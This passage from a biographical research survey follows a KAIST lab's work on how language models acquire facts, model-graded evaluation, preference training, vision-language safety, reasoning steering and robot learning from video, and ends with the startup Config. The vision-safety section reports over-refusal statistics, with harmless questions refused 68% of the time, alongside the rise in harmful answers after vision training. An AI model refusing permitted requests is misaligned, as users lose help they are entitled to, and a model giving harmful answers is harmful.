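They also compared several training conditions:

- **Repetition and paraphrase.** Identical copies produced bigger jumps, even on the paraphrased test sentences, but the model usually forgot them faster. For exact sentences halfway through the experiment's range of checkpoints, a was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. By the end of the comparison, the two methods had produced similar gains.
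- **Model size.** The model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion.
- **Amount of earlier training.** A checkpoint that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one that had seen about 170 billion.
- **Batch size.** This is the number of text sequences that the model processes before each update. Cutting it from 2,048 to 128 made each jump larger but forgetting faster. By extrapolation, the whole gain would vanish after dozens of times fewer training tokens.

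Chang and colleagues infer from these results that a model will never learn a fact, however long training lasts, if the fact appears so rarely that each gain disappears before the next exposure. This could explain why language models do badly on obscure facts. It also suggests that larger and more varied datasets help mainly because more facts appear often enough to be learned, since the model does not get better at learning each one.

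The results could also explain why developers remove duplicate text from training data. Copies make a model more likely to recite a passage than to use the fact in it, and much of their initial advantage soon fades. Both explanations are still hypotheses, because Chang and colleagues measured probabilities without checking the answers the model would write, and they tried only two batch sizes. If the limit does exist, it supports Seo's earlier argument for giving models access to an outside source, at least for rare facts.

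### Why learning slows late in pretraining

Joint first authors Jiyeon Kim and Hyunji Lee and their colleagues studied why language models become harder to update as pretraining goes on (*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, 2024).

Besides its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which earlier research had described as a kind of memory. Each contains a large set of memory vectors. For every token, the layer calculates a coefficient for each vector, multiplies the vector by it and adds up the results. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the model uses these vectors. Kim and colleagues average the size of each coefficient over a sample of text and divide by the total, so that the shares pᵢ add up to 1. The entropy of one layer is

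H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. Suppose a layer has four vectors. If it uses them equally, each share is 0.25 and H is 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one vector has a share of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, H is only 0.17.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily throughout pretraining in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and it fell most in the last layer. Kim and colleagues then trained checkpoints from different stages on medical abstracts mixed with invented facts like those in Chang's study. Later checkpoints learned fewer of the new facts and lost more of their performance on six other tasks. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining gave the best overall results, because the earliest ones were still weak at language in general.

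This seems to conflict with Chang's finding that each exposure produced about the same gain at every stage. But Chang and colleagues measured the immediate effect of an exposure while continuing OLMo's original training, whereas Kim and colleagues moved the model to a new kind of text and measured what it had retained at the end.

Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated, so changing the entropy directly is a better test. Kim and colleagues suspected that a late model keeps overwriting the few vectors it uses most, so they took the final checkpoint and increased the coefficients of the least-used half. When they raised these to about the layer's average or higher, the model generally learned more and forgot less, but a weaker setting made both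 worse.

The altered model still did not match a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same change tended to harm earlier checkpoints, so narrow use of memory is probably only part of the reason learning slows. The evidence comes from a single family of models. Kim and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to add knowledge later start from a checkpoint midway through pretraining.

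### Using supplied text instead of memory

A model can also receive the relevant text along with the question, as in reading comprehension. It may still ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, which is a problem when the text is more up to date. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Hyunji Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects whether a model uses the text. Instruction tuning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Developers usually mix examples that include supporting text with examples that don't.

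An earlier version of the paper, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), describes the method in detail. The researchers placed relevant text before each response but calculated the loss only on the response, so the model learned to use the text without having to learn to reproduce it. They trained three models on about 29,000 examples and compared them with versions trained on the same requests and responses without the text. On eleven question-answering datasets that supply a passage, the average score rose from 52.9 to 59.2 for Llama 2, from 57.7 to 61.5 for Llama 3.1, and from 60.2 to 66.5 for Qwen 2.5, though results on a few datasets got worse. The gains were much larger on NQ Conflict, a dataset designed to expose models that fail to follow the passage. Llama 2's score on it rose from 54.1 to 75.1.

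When the researchers withheld the passage, the models trained with supporting text did no better than the ordinary ones, and sometimes did worse. This is probably because a model rarely has to recall a fact during training if the fact is already in its input, so it gradually loses some of what it had stored. When the researchers also calculated the loss on the supporting text, the resulting model remembered more but made less use of passages. They suggest keeping both kinds of model and switching between them depending on whether a passage is available.

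## Evaluating models, and the move into robotics, 2023 to 2026

The tests described so far have answers that a program can check, such as a name or a date, but most requests to a chatbot don't. A request for a city traffic plan, for example, could have many good answers, and readers may disagree about which is best. From 2023, Seo's lab worked on scoring such answers, mostly by having one language model grade another's.

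### Scoring skills separately

The common way to evaluate a model was to ask people, or a strong model such as GPT-4, for one overall score. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) divides that score into twelve skills, including logical correctness, factuality, completeness, readability and harmlessness. Its test has 1,740 instructions from 122 existing datasets. GPT-4 picks the three skills that matter most for each instruction. A human or machine grader then scores each of those skills from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and a rubric that describes each score. A machine grader has to write its reasons before giving the score.

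Ten people also graded responses to 200 of the instructions, and Ye and colleagues compared their scores with GPT-4's. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732 when graders scored each skill separately and 0.673 when they gave one overall score. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

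Part of that gain may come from copying the overall score to every skill for the comparison, since a single score could never match a person who gave the same response 5 for readability and 2 for logic. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, the two methods tied at 0.45. Removing the reference answer made a bigger difference, lowering GPT-4's correlation to 0.566.

Separate scores are still useful for finding a model's weaknesses. Vicuna and WizardLM, two open models trained on GPT-3.5's responses, nearly matched GPT-3.5 in readability and conciseness but were far behind in logic and factual accuracy.

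### Prometheus, an open model for grading

Researchers who used GPT-4 as a grader could not inspect it, its developer could change it between experiments, and grading sixteen models on 1,000 instructions could cost more than $2,000. In *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), a team led by Seungone Kim trained an open replacement with 13 billion weights. Users write their own rubric, for example to grade whether a response is formal enough to send to a boss.

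GPT-4 produced nearly all the training data. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, which GPT-4 expanded to 1,000. It then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. This made 100,000 graded responses, with equal numbers at each score so that the model would not learn to favour any score. Kim and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on this data to read an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer, then write feedback followed by a score.

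Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with those of human graders, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's. But the test had only 45 items, with no coding or mathematics, and some of them came from data made in the same way as the training set. A year later, *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared a new version with the old one using the human scores from FLASK.

| Grader | Correlation with people, 45 items (2023) | Correlation with people, FLASK (2024) |
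|---|---|---|
| First Prometheus, 13 billion weights | 0.897 | 0.449 |
| Prometheus 2, larger version | not tested | 0.555 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.392 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4 (a newer version in 2024) | 0.882 | 0.679 |

On FLASK, a broader test, the first Prometheus was no better than GPT-3.5, although it had earlier matched GPT-4. Prometheus 2 was clearly better, though some of the improvement probably came from its starting model, Mixtral. Before any training as a grader, Mixtral scored 0.420 and the Llama 2 model behind the first version scored 0.263.

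Prometheus 2 can also choose the better of two responses. Kim and colleagues trained one model to give scores and another to make choices, then merged their weights. In the simplest form of merging,

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a particular weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, and α is 0.5, the merged weight is 0.4. Prometheus 2 uses a variant of this formula. The merged model did better than a single model trained on both tasks, and it halved the gap between open graders and GPT-4 in predicting which response people preferred.

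*The BiGGen Bench* (2025), by Seungone Kim and 31 co-authors including Seo, turned this work into a large benchmark. It covers nine capabilities and 77 tasks, and every prompt has its own rubric. The team used five grading models to assess 100 language models. Kyungjae Lee (2025) of LG AI Research, which built the benchmark with Seo's group, said its purpose was to find the model that best fits a user's needs.

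### Training for different preferences

People also want different things from a model, but developers usually train on preferences that most people share, and training a separate model for each user would be expensive. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried putting the user's preferences in the system message, the text that sets a model's behaviour before a conversation starts. Developers had usually trained open models only on generic system messages, such as "You are a helpful assistant."

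The researchers, led by Seongyun Lee and Sue Hyun Park, collected about 66,000 instructions. For each instruction, they used GPT-4 Turbo to write three system messages with different combinations of values, and a response to fit each message, producing 197,000 examples. One instruction asks for a Python function that finds the longer of two strings. One of its system messages describes a mentor who should offer several solutions to someone who knows basic programming, so the response gives more than one version of the function.

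They trained Janus, a model with 7 billion weights, on this data and tested it with 921 prompts containing new system messages. Human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 66.4% of comparisons, and as good as or better than those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model in 75.2%. When GPT-4 Turbo graded the models, Janus averaged 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for a version trained on the same responses without the system messages. Training on the responses therefore accounts for much of the benefit, and stating the preferences explicitly adds some more.

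Janus produced less toxic text than two similar-sized models, but Lee and colleagues warn that a model that follows stated preferences so readily may be easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. Someone also has to state the preferences, because the method does not infer them from earlier conversations.

### How adding vision weakens safety training

Developers often give a language model vision by connecting it to an image encoder and training it further on pictures with text. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether this damages the model's earlier safety training. They first removed unsafe text and images from the new data, so that harmful examples could not be the cause of any damage.

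The next table gives results for Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion weights. The first two columns show how often it gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. The last column shows how often it refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

| Version | Harmful answers, text only (%) | Harmful answers, with images (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
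| Before adding vision | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| After adding vision | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Vision and safety training together | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Safety training after vision | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |

The original model was safe partly because it refused so many requests. Adding vision made it less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and later safety training made it refuse both more often again.

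Earlier research had linked refusals to a group of the network's layers, in this case the sixth to the fourteenth. Lee and colleagues found that vision training changed these layers considerably. Freezing them during training preserved some of the model's safety, mainly on text. Freezing higher layers did not help, even though vision training had changed those more.

As a remedy, they propose merging model weights, as in Prometheus 2. They combined the weights of a safety-trained model, counted at 40%, with those of a model that had extra training in conversations about images, counted at 60%. The merged model gave harmful answers about as rarely as the safety-trained model, or more rarely, and kept most of the other model's ability with images. Merging also takes much less computation than another round of training.

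### Predicting and steering reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Researchers had usually searched this text for a fixed list of strategies, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead derived the categories of strategy from the text itself.

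A language model reads many chains of thought and describes how they differ, using pairs of opposites such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". The method converts these descriptions into vectors, groups similar ones, and writes a rubric for each group. A language model then uses the rubrics to classify every response. Lee and colleagues obtained 4,057 pairs from three reasoning models and reduced them to six broad ones. Human judges found the results reasonable in 92 to 97% of cases, compared with 51% for a fixed list of strategies.

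The researchers then used these categories to improve answers. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a correct answer when a model uses strategy s:

P(correct | s) = P(s | correct) × P(correct) ÷ P(s)

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and works bottom-up in 50% of its correct answers and 40% of all its answers. Its chance of being right is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 75%, when it works bottom-up, and 50% when it works top-down. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the best strategy for each question and told the model to use it.

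This raised scores by 2.5 to 8.3% across five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.0%. On two safety tests, the share of safe responses rose from 91.1% to 95.5% and from 89.1% to 95.4%. However, the researchers steered the models only on questions the models had first answered wrongly or unsafely, and left the other answers unchanged. Steering therefore could not spoil a good answer in these tests, but it might in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

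They also found that the format of the training questions affected reasoning far more than their subject did. Models trained on multiple-choice questions wrote short, structured reasoning, while those trained on open questions wrote longer chains and checked their work more often. Merging the two kinds of model produced reasoning between these two styles.

### Posts at Twelve Labs and Meta

Seo held advisory posts in industry throughout this period. According to The Org, Seo began advising LBox in March 2020, Twelve Labs, which develops AI for understanding video, in June 2021, and Supercoder in August 2021. Seo became chief scientist of Twelve Labs in January 2023. The lab had already worked with the company in 2021, when, LK Lab reports, Seo, the student Hanseok Oh and Aiden Lee of Twelve Labs won the retrieval track of a video-search competition.

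The job at Meta is harder to confirm. Wowtale calls Seo a former AI researcher there but gives no dates or duties, and The Org's career history does not list the job. The 2019 Facebook Fellowship was an award for doctoral study, so it does not show that Seo worked at the company.

### Learning movement from unlabelled video

Seo's research moved towards robotics with a paper on learning from video. A robot normally learns from recordings that pair camera images with the exact movements of its arm. To make these recordings, a person usually has to operate the robot by remote control. The internet has vast numbers of videos of people handling objects, but these don't include movement commands.

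Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, proposed a way to use such videos, called LAPA. Seonghyeon Ye and Joel Jang led the work during internships at Microsoft Research and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Seo was one of five senior advisers. The method has three stages:

1. An encoder looks at two frames of a video, a short time apart, and produces a code. A decoder receives the first frame and the code and has to reconstruct the second frame. It already has the first frame, so the code only needs to describe what changed. Each code is four symbols long, with eight possible values for each symbol, which allows 8⁴ = 4,096 codes.
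2. The encoder labels every video with these codes. A model that handles both images and language then learns to predict the next code from the current frame and an instruction, such as "take the broccoli out of the pot".
3. The researchers replace the model's output layer and train it on a small set of real robot recordings, so that it produces arm movements instead of codes.

Nobody assigns meanings to the codes, but many match recognisable movements. In one model, the code 1, 1, 3, 2 means roughly "down and to the left", even for different robots. Some codes also describe camera movements.

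The main test used a real robot arm that had to put objects in a sink, cover them with a towel and knock them over. Each model made 54 attempts and received partial credit for incomplete ones. OpenVLA, then the leading open model for robot control, was trained on data that includes the recorded arm movements. Bridge and Open-X are collections of robot recordings, and Open-X is the more varied of the two.

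| Model | Data used before the final training | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAPA's base model | No robot data | 21.2 |
| OpenVLA | Bridge, with movements | 30.8 |
| LAPA's base model | Bridge, with movements | 32.6 |
| LAPA | Videos of people only | 34.0 |
| LAPA | Bridge, video only | 36.8 |
| OpenVLA | Open-X, with movements | 43.9 |
| LAPA | Open-X, video only | 50.1 |

Surprisingly, LAPA did better without the recorded movements. Ye and colleagues suggest that models trained on recorded movements adapt too closely to one robot's arm, which would explain why LAPA's advantage appeared when the arm changed. In a simulation where the robot stayed the same, recorded movements worked better, with 77% success compared with 62% for LAPA. LAPA's lead over OpenVLA on Open-X is also modest, since 6.2 points is about three successes in 54 attempts.

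The result with videos of people is the most important for Seo's later work, because it suggests that a robot can learn something useful from human movement. Training LAPA also took only 272 hours of processor time, compared with 21,500 hours on slower processors for OpenVLA. But LAPA was worse than OpenVLA at picking things up. It reached the object more often, but then closed the gripper too early. A few thousand codes may be too coarse for such precise movements.

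Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, had already learned action codes from video alone in simulated environments, and LAPA extended the idea to real robots and language instructions. Later researchers have kept the general approach but changed the codes. *ConLA* (2026) applies LAPA's training method to human videos but learns the codes differently. *ReLAP* (2026) describes LAPA as an early approach and cites work showing that continuous values capture fine movement better than a fixed set of symbols. It trains on sequences of movements, so that each prediction must stay useful for the ones that follow.

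### Config

Seo co-founded Config three months after the LAPA paper appeared. The company, based in Seoul and San Jose, sells training data to developers of robotic foundation models, large models trained on many kinds of movement data and meant to control robots across many tasks. In May 2026 it announced a $27 million seed round led by Samsung Venture Investment, at a valuation of more than $200 million. Investment arms of Hyundai, LG and SK Telecom also took part, as did the Berkeley robotics professor Pieter Abbeel.

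Reports disagree on Config's total funding and number of co-founders. Wowtale puts the funding at $34 million and says Seo has four co-founders. TechRound, a business news site, puts it at about $35 million. Machine Herald (2026), whose articles a language model writes, also gives $35 million but counts three co-founders.

Config says it has collected more than 100,000 hours of human motion data, over 30 times the size of AgiBot World, which Wowtale calls the largest comparable open dataset. Nearly 300 people work on data production in Seoul and Hanoi, and the company aims to reach one million hours. Co-founder Jack Bang said the company already had revenue from manufacturers, system integrators, and agricultural and defence companies. Wowtale reports that it is targeting $10 million in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, while TechRound gives the year as 2027.

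Seo explained the business to the news site TechCrunch by comparing robots with language models. The text for training a language model already exists on the internet, but someone has to record every movement for a robot, which takes a robot, a building and staff. Human movements are easier to record, but a person's hand and a robot's gripper move differently. Seo compared training a robot on unconverted human movements to expecting a model trained on English to do well at Korean tasks. "The data must be converted, not the model," Seo said, and called the conversion technology Config's main technical advantage.

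This differs from LAPA, which learns from the original video and leaves the adjustment to the final round of robot training. Converting the data first would let Config sell the same recordings to companies with different models and robots. It is unclear whether this works better, because Config has published figures on the amount of data but not on how well robots perform after training on it.

Config compares itself to TSMC, which makes chips for competing companies without selling its own devices. But Config plans a cloud service that would let customers control robots with its foundation model. TechRound notes that this would take the company beyond supplying data. It could also bring Config into competition with some of the model developers it wants as customers.

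### Present position at KAIST

Seo has continued to publish with KAIST students while running Config. ML Anthology lists three of his papers at the 2026 ICLR conference, including *The CoT Encyclopedia*. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, lists another 2026 paper, led by Jiyeon Kim. This paper returns to the lab's earlier work on updating facts. It tests 14 models on long texts in which facts keep changing, and finds that even the strongest are slow to register changes and easily distracted.

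Seo's current rank is uncertain. The Org lists Seo as an assistant professor since 2021. A speaker profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, has "Associate Professor" in the heading but "Assistant Professor" in the biography. Seo may have been promoted after the biography was written, but neither profile gives a date for a promotion.
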